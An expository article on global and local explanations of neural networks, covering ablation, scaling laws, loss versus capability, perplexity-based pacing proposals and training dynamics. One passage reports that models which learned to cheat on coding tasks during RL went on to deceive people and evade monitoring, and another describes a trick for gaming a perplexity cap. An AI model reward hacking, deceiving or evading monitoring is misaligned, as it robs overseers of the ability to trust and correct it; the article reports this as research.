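# Global and local explanations of neural networks, and why local methods work upward from parameters and layers

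## What makes an explanation of a neural network global or local?

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or continuing a piece of text. Training produces a working program but no description of how it works. Researchers who work on explaining neural networks try to supply that description.

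A global explanation of a neural network describes it with a few large-scale quantities, such as its size, the amount of training data and its average error, without referring to its individual parameters. A local explanation starts from those parameters and the units they connect, and builds up to an account of what they compute.

### The parts of a network

Researchers write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image or a sentence in numerical form, and θ (theta) is the set of all parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine what the network computes. The function is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers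 unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes when it processes an input. They change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. A neuron is a hidden unit in a layer of this kind, meaning it is neither an input nor an output. Its incoming weights determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights determine what its activation adds to later layers.

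Training needs a measure of failure, the loss L(θ). For language models this is the average error in predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The parameters start out random, and each training step applies the rule

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old)),

where ∇L, the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. Each step therefore moves the parameters a little way downhill. Nothing in this procedure is secret, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out: anyone running it can record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view the obstacle to understanding is complexity, since a modern system may have hundreds of billions of parameters, all interacting.

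Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form that is convenient for analyzing its parts. The model first turns each token in the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Layers come in pairs, with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head computes a vector for every token, blends these vectors in proportions that depend on the text, and adds the result to the stream at the receiving token. The MLP layer contains the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

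At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An attention layer's output is likewise the sum of its heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual formula, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one big matrix, is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and summing. This matters for explanation because it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution to a sum, and to remove that contribution.

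### Ablation

Ablation means removing or weakening part of a network and observing how the output changes. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this in a transformer by multiplying the output of each attention head or MLP layer by 1 or 0 just before it joins the residual stream. The parameters don't change, so the experimenter can restore a component by setting its factor back to 1. Michel and colleagues introduced the method for attention heads in 2019. They tried it on all 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed very little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Ablation is useful because it intervenes on the network, so it can test whether arithmetic depends on a head that is active during arithmetic.

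*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. Switching off the five attention heads most important for GSM8K lowered the model's score by about 41%. It also lowered a separate arithmetic score by about 60%, but general performance by only about 1%. Switching off five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6%, with a spread almost as large as the drop.

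There is a catch in the word "remove", because something has to stand where the output was. Zero looks neutral, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value: nothing in training makes zero a resting state for a head. The main alternatives are these:

- mean ablation, which puts in the part's average output over some reference set of inputs;
- resample ablation, which puts in its output on a different, altered input;
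- optimal ablation, which puts in whichever constant hurts the loss least.

Zero ablation and mean ablation measure slightly different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper therefore treats a large drop under zero ablation as evidence only that the network needs the heads under complete removal. The choice made little difference in the Llama experiment, where mean ablation of the same five heads still lowered GSM8K performance by about 36%.

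### Two scales of description

A gas can be explained at either scale. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). The formula doesn't describe individual molecules, and countless arrangements of them share the same pressure and temperature. A physicist could instead follow the molecules and derive the pressure from the combined force of their collisions with the walls. The essay *interpretability through two lenses biology and physics* applies this comparison to language models. Universal regularities such as scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing power, correspond to thermodynamics, while other researchers identify particular mechanisms inside the models.

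A global explanation accounts for a network in terms of a few macroscopic variables, without reference to individual parameters or units. A macroscopic variable is a summary quantity, such as the loss or the total size of the weights, that can have the same value for many different parameter settings. Physicists call the step from fine detail to such variables coarse-graining, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ignoring irrelevant detail systematically. Doing so systematically requires choosing variables for which the missing detail makes no difference to the question at hand.

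A local explanation is built from the network's own parts: its parameters, neurons, attention heads and layers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Under this definition, a local explanation has to cover what each part does and how the parts connect, so a list of parts is not enough. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, seeks explanations of this kind, which is why Bereska and Gavves (2024) call its approach "bottom-up" in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*.

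The comparison with a gas is imperfect because nobody can record the motion of every molecule in a room, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can print out all its weights. Simon and colleagues still consider it "all but hopeless" to build theories that track individual parameters in practical systems. A preference for global explanation therefore rests on the limits of what people can understand rather than a lack of data.

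The two kinds also discard different information. The post *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares a sample from a dataset with a summary statistic. The sample gives a few items exactly and leaves the rest unknown, while the statistic somewhat restricts the dataset as a whole but still allows any individual item to vary. A local explanation, such as an exact account of one attention head, is like the sample, and a global one, such as a value for the loss, is like the statistic. Neither contains all the information in the other, and adding more of one does not quickly produce the other.

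In practice, explanations range between the global and local extremes. Researchers study single neurons, patterns spread across several neurons, and the overall geometry of activity in a large population of units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats these as descriptions of the same computation at different scales. The population studies fall somewhere in the middle of the range. Researchers have not even settled what the right parts are, since neurons, parameters and heads often fail to match any clear function, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). In *Dmitry’s Koan*, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob goes further and denies that anyone can interpret a network as such: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." If he is right, an explanation that does not state its scale is incomplete.

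### Two networks that compute the same function

Networks small enough to check by hand illustrate the difference between global and local explanations. Suppose the task is to compute the absolute value |x|, which is x for positive numbers and −x for negative ones.

Network A has two neurons. The first computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum:

A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

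Network B has one neuron and a skip connection, a path that carries the input straight to the output, here with weight −1:

B(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x.

Networks A and B give the same output for every input x. At x = 3, A gives 3 + 0 = 3 and B gives 6 − 3 = 3. At x = −3, both give 0 + 3 = 3. For any positive x, A gives x + 0 and B gives 2x − x, which both equal x. For any negative x, both give −x.

Now switch off one neuron in each.

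| | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 3 | 3 |
| B, intact | 3 | 3 |
| A without its second neuron | 3 | 0 |
| B without its neuron | −3 | 3 |

Network A outputs 0 for negative inputs but still works on positive ones, because it uses a separate neuron for each sign. Network B still works on negative inputs, but its answers for positive inputs have the wrong sign. Its skip connection always supplies −x, which is correct for negative inputs, and its neuron normally adds 2x when the input is positive to correct the sign.

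Mean ablation gives different outputs. Each ablated neuron has an average activation of 1.5 over the two inputs, 3 and −3. With the activation fixed at that average, A outputs 4.5 and 1.5, and B outputs 0 and 6. The networks still differ, but the mechanism would be harder to guess from these outputs alone.

Networks A and B both fit the global description "a small ReLU network with zero error on the absolute value function." A more detailed global description could distinguish them, since A has four weights whose squares sum to 4, and B has three whose squares sum to 6. These differences do not show how either network works, and simple rescaling can remove the difference in sums. Multiplying the incoming weight of A's first neuron by about 1.93 and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number raises A's sum to 6. A still computes the same function, with one neuron per side.

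A local explanation of A, however, is false of B, even though it predicts all of B's outputs correctly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if its final predictions match the network's, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the network's causal structure at each stage. Only explanatory faithfulness distinguishes A from B, and no amount of testing on intact networks would reveal the difference.

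### The textbook meaning of "global" and "local"

Textbooks on explainable AI use "global" and "local" in a different sense. In *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, global interpretability concerns how a trained model makes predictions in general, and local interpretability concerns why it made one particular prediction, so "local" means near one input. In the chapter's example, a model of house prices, floor area may have a complicated effect on price across the whole market. For one flat of 100 square metres, the effect may be close to linear if the area varies by only 10 square metres either way.

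*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) makes the textbook distinction precise for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. A set of input features is a local sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. It is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every possible input. For example, if a rule grants loans only to applicants with a steady income and no past default, the lack of a steady income is a local sufficient reason for refusing an applicant. Neither feature alone is a global sufficient reason, because approval depends on both.

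Neither definition refers to weights or neurons, and both would give the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, as A and B do. Molnar's chapter, by contrast, counts knowledge of a model's weights and structure as part of *global* interpretability, although that knowledge would be local if classified by scale of description. So an explanation can be global under one distinction and local under the other, and each combination has examples.

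| | Whole-model explanation | Single-prediction explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** (no reference to individual parts) | A scaling law | Input attribution that treats the model as a black box |
| **Local** (built from the network's parts) | A decomposition of all the parameters | A graph of the computation on one prompt |

Input attribution, in the upper right cell, fits its category least well. It measures how much each part of the input influenced an output, for instance by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes. An influence score is hardly a large-scale quantity like loss, but input attribution belongs in the upper row because it leaves out the network's internals.

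The |x| networks provide an example for each of the same four cells. "Zero error on the task" is a global explanation of the whole model. For the single input −3, a global explanation is that raising the input to −2 lowers the output from 3 to 2, which a black-box test shows for both A and B. The full list of weights, with the role of each neuron, is a local explanation of the whole model. A local explanation for the single input −3 traces the output of 3 to the second neuron in A and to the skip connection in B.

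Other usages exist. For example, Simon and colleagues call scaling laws "local theories" because each covers only a small piece of the technology. From here on, "global" and "local" always refer to the scale of description, and the textbook pair goes by the longer names in the table's top row, "whole-model explanation" and "single-prediction explanation".

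## How can performance be predicted without looking inside the network?

Before spending millions of dollars on training a language model, a company can use scaling laws to estimate how well the model will predict text. The estimate is fairly accurate and is based on a few counts, such as the number of parameters and training tokens. Scaling laws are among the simplest global explanations because they can be used without looking inside the network.

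### The formula

The best-known version is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from the results of earlier training runs.

The loss L is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave every correct token a 100% chance would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e^L. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

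E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with unlimited data. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable, so a sentence that begins "She walked into the" can continue in many ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. With β = 0.37, each doubling of the data cuts the data term by about 22%.

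### How researchers estimated the constants

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published scaling laws for language models in 2020 and advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula above to the results.

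In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered about 240 of the training runs from a published figure. The 2022 constants fitted these points poorly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take over 600,000 training runs, but the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. The team later traced the problem to fitting software that had stopped too early.

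| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

### A worked prediction

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built to test their conclusions. With the 2024 constants,

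- the size term is 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 ≈ 0.081;
- the data term is 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 0.075.

Adding E gives a loss of about 1.97, or a perplexity of about 7.2. The 2022 constants give a loss of 1.94. Both losses are extrapolations, because the model is about four times the size of the largest models used in the fit.

Most of the predicted loss is E, which no amount of training can remove. Model size and data together account for only about 0.16. Differences in loss between good models are therefore small, and a gap of 0.03 can reflect a large difference in computing power.

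### Dividing a fixed budget

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND. For the model above that is about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. A developer with this budget could train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. The 2024 constants give these predictions:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
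|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.8 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.01 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.99 |

The split between parameters and data is best when 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more data, which means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.51 here. With a hundred times more compute, the best number of parameters is therefore about 10.6 times larger and the best amount of data about 9.4 times larger. For the budget in the table, the optimum is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what Hoffmann's team chose.

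The team's published 2022 constants give a best size of about 32 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, rather than 70 billion parameters. The team had also relied on other methods. The loss curve is so flat near its minimum that two fits can give nearly the same loss but differ by a factor of two on the best size. Under the 2022 constants, moving from 70 to 32 billion parameters improves the loss by less than 0.01. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting how well a model will do than for choosing its exact size.

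### Does the formula explain anything?

The formula has no terms for individual weights, attention heads or circuits. Its constants come from curve fitting, and it would be just as good a summary if the fit had given β = 0.2. Seen this way, the formula only describes the results of a few hundred training runs.

But the formula can answer some "why" questions. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute as Chinchilla. It was four times as large as Chinchilla but performed worse. In the formula, Gopher's size term is smaller than Chinchilla's, at 0.050, but its data term is larger, at 0.132, giving a predicted loss of 2.00. Changing the amount of data would change the loss as the formula predicts, and a list of Gopher's circuits would not show this as directly. This seems enough to explain the difference between the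 two models. It does not explain the formula itself, in particular why the exponents have the values they do.

### Deriving an exponent from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the data exponent from two properties of the training text. Their argument applies to models limited by data, not by size.

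The first property is how much context helps. A reader who has seen more of the preceding text is less uncertain about the next token, and the remaining uncertainty falls towards a floor roughly as n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens. The second is how quickly tokens lose their connection to one another. The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−κ. (The paper writes β for κ, but β already has a meaning here.)

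A model can only learn from a correlation that stands out from chance. In a sample of P tokens, the random noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). Setting n^−κ equal to this noise gives the longest distance over which the model can use context:

n* ≈ P^(1/(2κ)).

More data therefore lets the model use context from further back. Substituting n* into the first relation gives the loss above the floor, which shrinks as P^(−γ/(2κ)).

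For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185. Ten times more text should lengthen the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and remove about 35% of the excess loss. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on growing portions of each dataset, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates, although they had adjusted nothing to fit those curves.

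The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to exploit a correlation once it becomes detectable. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this held for their transformers over short distances, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks. So the text alone determines the exponent only if the architecture is good enough. Measuring γ also requires a network, because there are too many possible long contexts to count. The team estimated γ from the losses of a well-trained model and checked that several different architectures gave about the same value.

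This is an advance over curve fitting, but it covers only one of the two exponents and none of the other constants. The usable context in the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models handle contexts of over 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. Power laws in the text may not be necessary, since Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues in which a similar law appeared for data without any, such as random walks on graphs. Other theories derive power laws from the dynamics of training or from many small skills that a network learns one by one.

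### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Developers now train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and scaling laws describe this stage. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

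The gap between loss and ability became easier to see in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss, but score 127 and 149 for capability, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, who attributes much of the gain to RL. Loss can even rank two models the wrong way round. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists GPT-4.5 with a loss of about 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902, and a capability score of only 137. (These losses are much lower than the 1.97 above because OpenAI measured them on its own code.)

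The mismatch between loss and capability is just as large over a longer period. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss had improved little in the almost three years between them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. General capability indices show no such acceleration. To explain the gap, researchers at METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, hypothesise that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

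Loss is even less informative about dispositions, such as whether a model is honest. Two companies could start from the same pretrained network, and so the same pretraining loss, then train it with different rewards and get models that behave quite differently. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other settings, as the columnist 极客慢生活 notes in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026). A pretraining loss recorded before the cheating began could not have predicted this behavior.

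### Better methods shift the curve

The constants in a scaling law hold only for the training recipe they were fitted to. A better architecture or cleaner data gives a lower loss for the same N and D, so the old constants overestimate the new model's loss.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the size of such improvements. They combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 operations per model. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han had to judge results by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because changing the training text can change what the loss means as well as its value, which would have made comparing losses unfair.

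Some improvements also change the shape of the curve, because they help small models a little and large models a lot. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the same technique saves 10% at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a large one. A law fitted to small models would then underestimate how much the technique helps large models.

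It can be hard to tell from the loss alone why its trend has changed. The break in OpenAI's curve looks like a sudden acceleration in research, but it also fits another explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and larger training runs in quick succession.

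### Perplexity as a speed limit for AI

Pachocki published the losses to propose that AI developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their essay calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". The essay does not name a first limit or anyone to enforce it.

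Loss is a reasonable choice because it changes smoothly and has stayed useful while benchmarks became too easy. Pachocki's figures also suggest that loss has some relation to ability. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a log-perplexity (that is, a loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A limit on loss would be harder to get around than a limit on compute, because it covers any improvement in pretraining, including better algorithms that achieve more with the same compute.

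Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss "an excellent research tool". oaoage summarises three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the gains from RL. Developers can change it by altering the training setup or the evaluation format. A cap would also push companies towards more RL, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Kaplan would rather track several things, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

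The second drawback is that a highly capable model can have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine such a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and −log 0 is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones, and it is not always clear what counts as a trick. For example, a company could have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens.

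Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep inventing better algorithms without using them in frontier training runs, and could then catch up very quickly if the limit failed. They think it's plausible that RL alone could already turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome the limit as a first step if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, and would like to add restrictions on algorithmic progress.

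The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start and conceded that perplexity does not account for advances outside pretraining. They disagree about how far to rely on a single global number, and the evidence from GPT-4o and o3 supports Kaplan's position better.

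## How can training be described without following each parameter?

A scaling law predicts the loss at the end of training but not how the network changes along the way. The training rule describes every change, but using it requires tracking every weight. Some researchers are looking for an intermediate description based on a few macroscopic variables, whose values they can predict throughout training without tracking the individual weights.

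### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues proposed the name "learning mechanics" for this research, by analogy with physics. During training, a network moves through the space of possible weights, and the gradient acts like a force. They want a mathematical theory, derived from the training rule, that makes numerical predictions about the course of training, the activations, the final weights and the performance. It would mostly describe aggregate statistics, meaning averages over many weights or examples, and it would predict typical behavior rather than give worst-case guarantees.

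They point to five bodies of work as evidence that such a theory is possible:

- exact solutions for simplified networks, such as deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function like ReLU;
- limits, such as letting the number of neurons per layer (the width) go to infinity, where only the population of neurons matters;
- simple empirical laws, including scaling laws;
- theories of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the step size η, or learning rate;
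- universal behaviour, which appears in networks with different designs and training data.

The infinite-width limit has two forms, depending on the scale of the initial weights. In the "lazy" form, each weight barely moves, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. This makes exact predictions possible, but the hidden activations never adapt to the data. In the "rich" form, the activations adapt as they do in real networks, but the mathematics is harder.

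Many theorists believe that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a numerical simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and concede that nobody has made it precise or proved it. It would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit they could not get another way.

### Closure in a network with two weights

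A set of macroscopic variables is closed if its present values determine its future values without any information about the weights. To illustrate this condition, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its output for the input 1 is s = ab. If the target is 1, the squared-error loss is ½(ab − 1)².

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient:

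da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a.

By the product rule, s changes at the rate

ds/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (1 − s)(a² + b²).

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, because they change at the same rate. Then a² = b² = s, and the equation becomes

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

The weights no longer appear in the equation, so the current value of s is enough to calculate s at any later time. From s = 0.01, the output reaches 0.5 at t ≈ 2.3 and 0.99 at t ≈ 4.6. Training looks stalled at first, then speeds up and levels off.

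The equation also explains why networks learn some things before others. If the target is 3 instead of 1, the same steps give ds/dt = 2s(3 − s), and s gets halfway to its target at t ≈ 0.95 instead of 2.3. Under suitable starting conditions, the training of a deep linear network with many weights can be described by separate equations of this kind, one for each component of the relation between inputs and targets. The network learns the strongest components first.

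If a and b start unequal, s is no longer enough:

| | a | b | s = ab | Loss | a² − b² | ds/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Unequal start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.99 | 0.909 |

The two networks have the same output and the same loss, but the second learns five times as fast. The missing information is c = a² − b². Its rate of change is 2a(1 − s)b − 2b(1 − s)a = 0, so c keeps its initial value throughout training. Since (a² + b²)² = c² + 4s², the equation for s becomes

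ds/dt = (1 − s)√(c² + 4s²).

With c included, the description is closed again. It has as many variables as the network has weights, but one of them never changes.

The constant c comes from a symmetry. Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged, just as rescaling a neuron left the |x| network's function unchanged. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities for ReLU neurons, attention layers and other parts with such symmetries. Training with finite steps changes these quantities slightly. In the two-weight network, each step multiplies c by 1 − η²(1 − s)², so c shrinks by 0.8% when η = 0.1 and s = 0.1.

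### Fifteen variables for 720 parameters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, prove general conditions for closure. Their first theorem concerns a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The outputs respond to the loss at a rate that depends on a matrix K, which in the two-weight network is the single number a² + b². The outputs alone give a closed description for every loss function only if any two weight settings with the same outputs also have the same K. The table shows a case where this condition fails.

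The second theorem applies to any set of variables. The set is closed exactly when all weight settings that give the variables the same values also give them the same rates of change. Researchers can therefore test a proposed set before running any training.

The third theorem concerns compression, because a closed description is of little use if it is as large as the network. It gives conditions under which a fixed number of variables is still enough as the network grows. It also shows that a description needs at least as many variables as there are independent ways for the quantities it predicts to vary.

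Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a network with 240 ReLU neurons. Each neuron has an input weight w, a bias b (a constant added to its input) and an output weight a, so the network has 720 parameters. The training set had only three inputs, −1, 0 and 1. The neurons fell into three groups according to which inputs activated them. Every neuron in a group follows the same linear equations, so averages over the group are enough to describe training. The averages of aw, ab, wb, a² + w² and a² + b² for each group form a closed set of 15 variables.

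They then calculated the training twice, once with all 720 parameters and once with the 15 averages. The predicted outputs differed by about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. The lazy approximation, which holds K at its starting value, became less accurate as training went on.

The result is exact only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs, and the experiment covered a short stretch of training in which none did. The reduction to 15 variables also depends on many neurons sharing a group. If all 240 neurons responded to different sets of inputs, five averages per group would come to 1,200 variables, more than the network has parameters. A closed description can be this small here because it predicts the outputs only for the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a class of these networks with m neurons, an exact description of the output for every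 possible input needs at least 2m variables, or 480 for a network of this size.

### The edge of stability

Exact closure is rare, but some macroscopic variables follow simple laws even in networks that nobody can solve. The best-studied example is the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction. This equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

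Suppose there is one weight x and the loss is ½Sx², where S is the sharpness. The gradient is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

x(new) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

The weight approaches the minimum at 0 only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. If S = 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and after 50 steps x has shrunk to 0.5% of its starting value. If S = 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so the weight jumps to the other side of the valley and lands higher up each time. After 50 steps, x is 117 times its starting value.

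In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that successful training does not keep the sharpness safely below 2/η. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set. While the sharpness was below the threshold, it tended to rise, an effect they call progressive sharpening. In a VGG, an image-recognition network, trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping it below the threshold throughout would therefore require a step size below about 0.0009, which would make training very slow.

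With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness rose to 2/η and the weights began to oscillate, as the calculation for one weight predicts. But training did not break down. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss fell over longer periods while going up and down from step to step. In one experiment, the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through. The sharpness immediately started rising again from about 200 and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

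The two-weight network shows how oscillation can keep training from breaking down. At any solution with ab = 1, the sharpness is a² + b². With η = 0.1, the solution a = b = 1 is stable because its sharpness is 2, but the solution a = 4.6, b ≈ 0.217 is unstable because its sharpness is about 21.2. If training starts close to the second solution, the output swings above and below 1 by growing amounts. But each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − s)², so larger swings shrink this difference faster. This also lowers the sharpness, and training settles at a different solution, with a sharpness a little under 19.

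The same thing happens in general, as Damian and colleagues showed with a more detailed approximation of the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on that result by averaging over the oscillations. If the weights swing back and forth along the most curved direction, the average gradient is approximately

∇L + ½σ²∇S,

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings and ∇S is the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. The ordinary effect of curvature cancels out, because it changes sign with each swing. The extra term depends on the square of the swing, so it always has the same sign. Gradient descent then reduces the sharpness as well as the loss, although nobody told it to.

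Only one value of σ² makes this extra push balance progressive sharpening and hold S at 2/η. Substituting that value gives an equation for a smooth path, the central flow. In tests on several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the average of the real training path, and in a small vision transformer it also predicted the size of the oscillations.

The central flow is only partly a global explanation. It removes the oscillations, but computing it still requires following every weight. The derivation is informal and covers full-batch training, whereas practical training computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The theory also takes rising sharpness as given, and nobody has yet explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

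### Do language models train at the edge?

With small random batches, the law holds for a different measure of curvature. *SGD at the Edge of Stability (2026)* describes earlier work by Andreyev and Beneventano, who found that the sharpness of the whole loss then stays below 2/η, while the curvature of each batch's own loss, measured along that batch's gradient, settles at 2/η.

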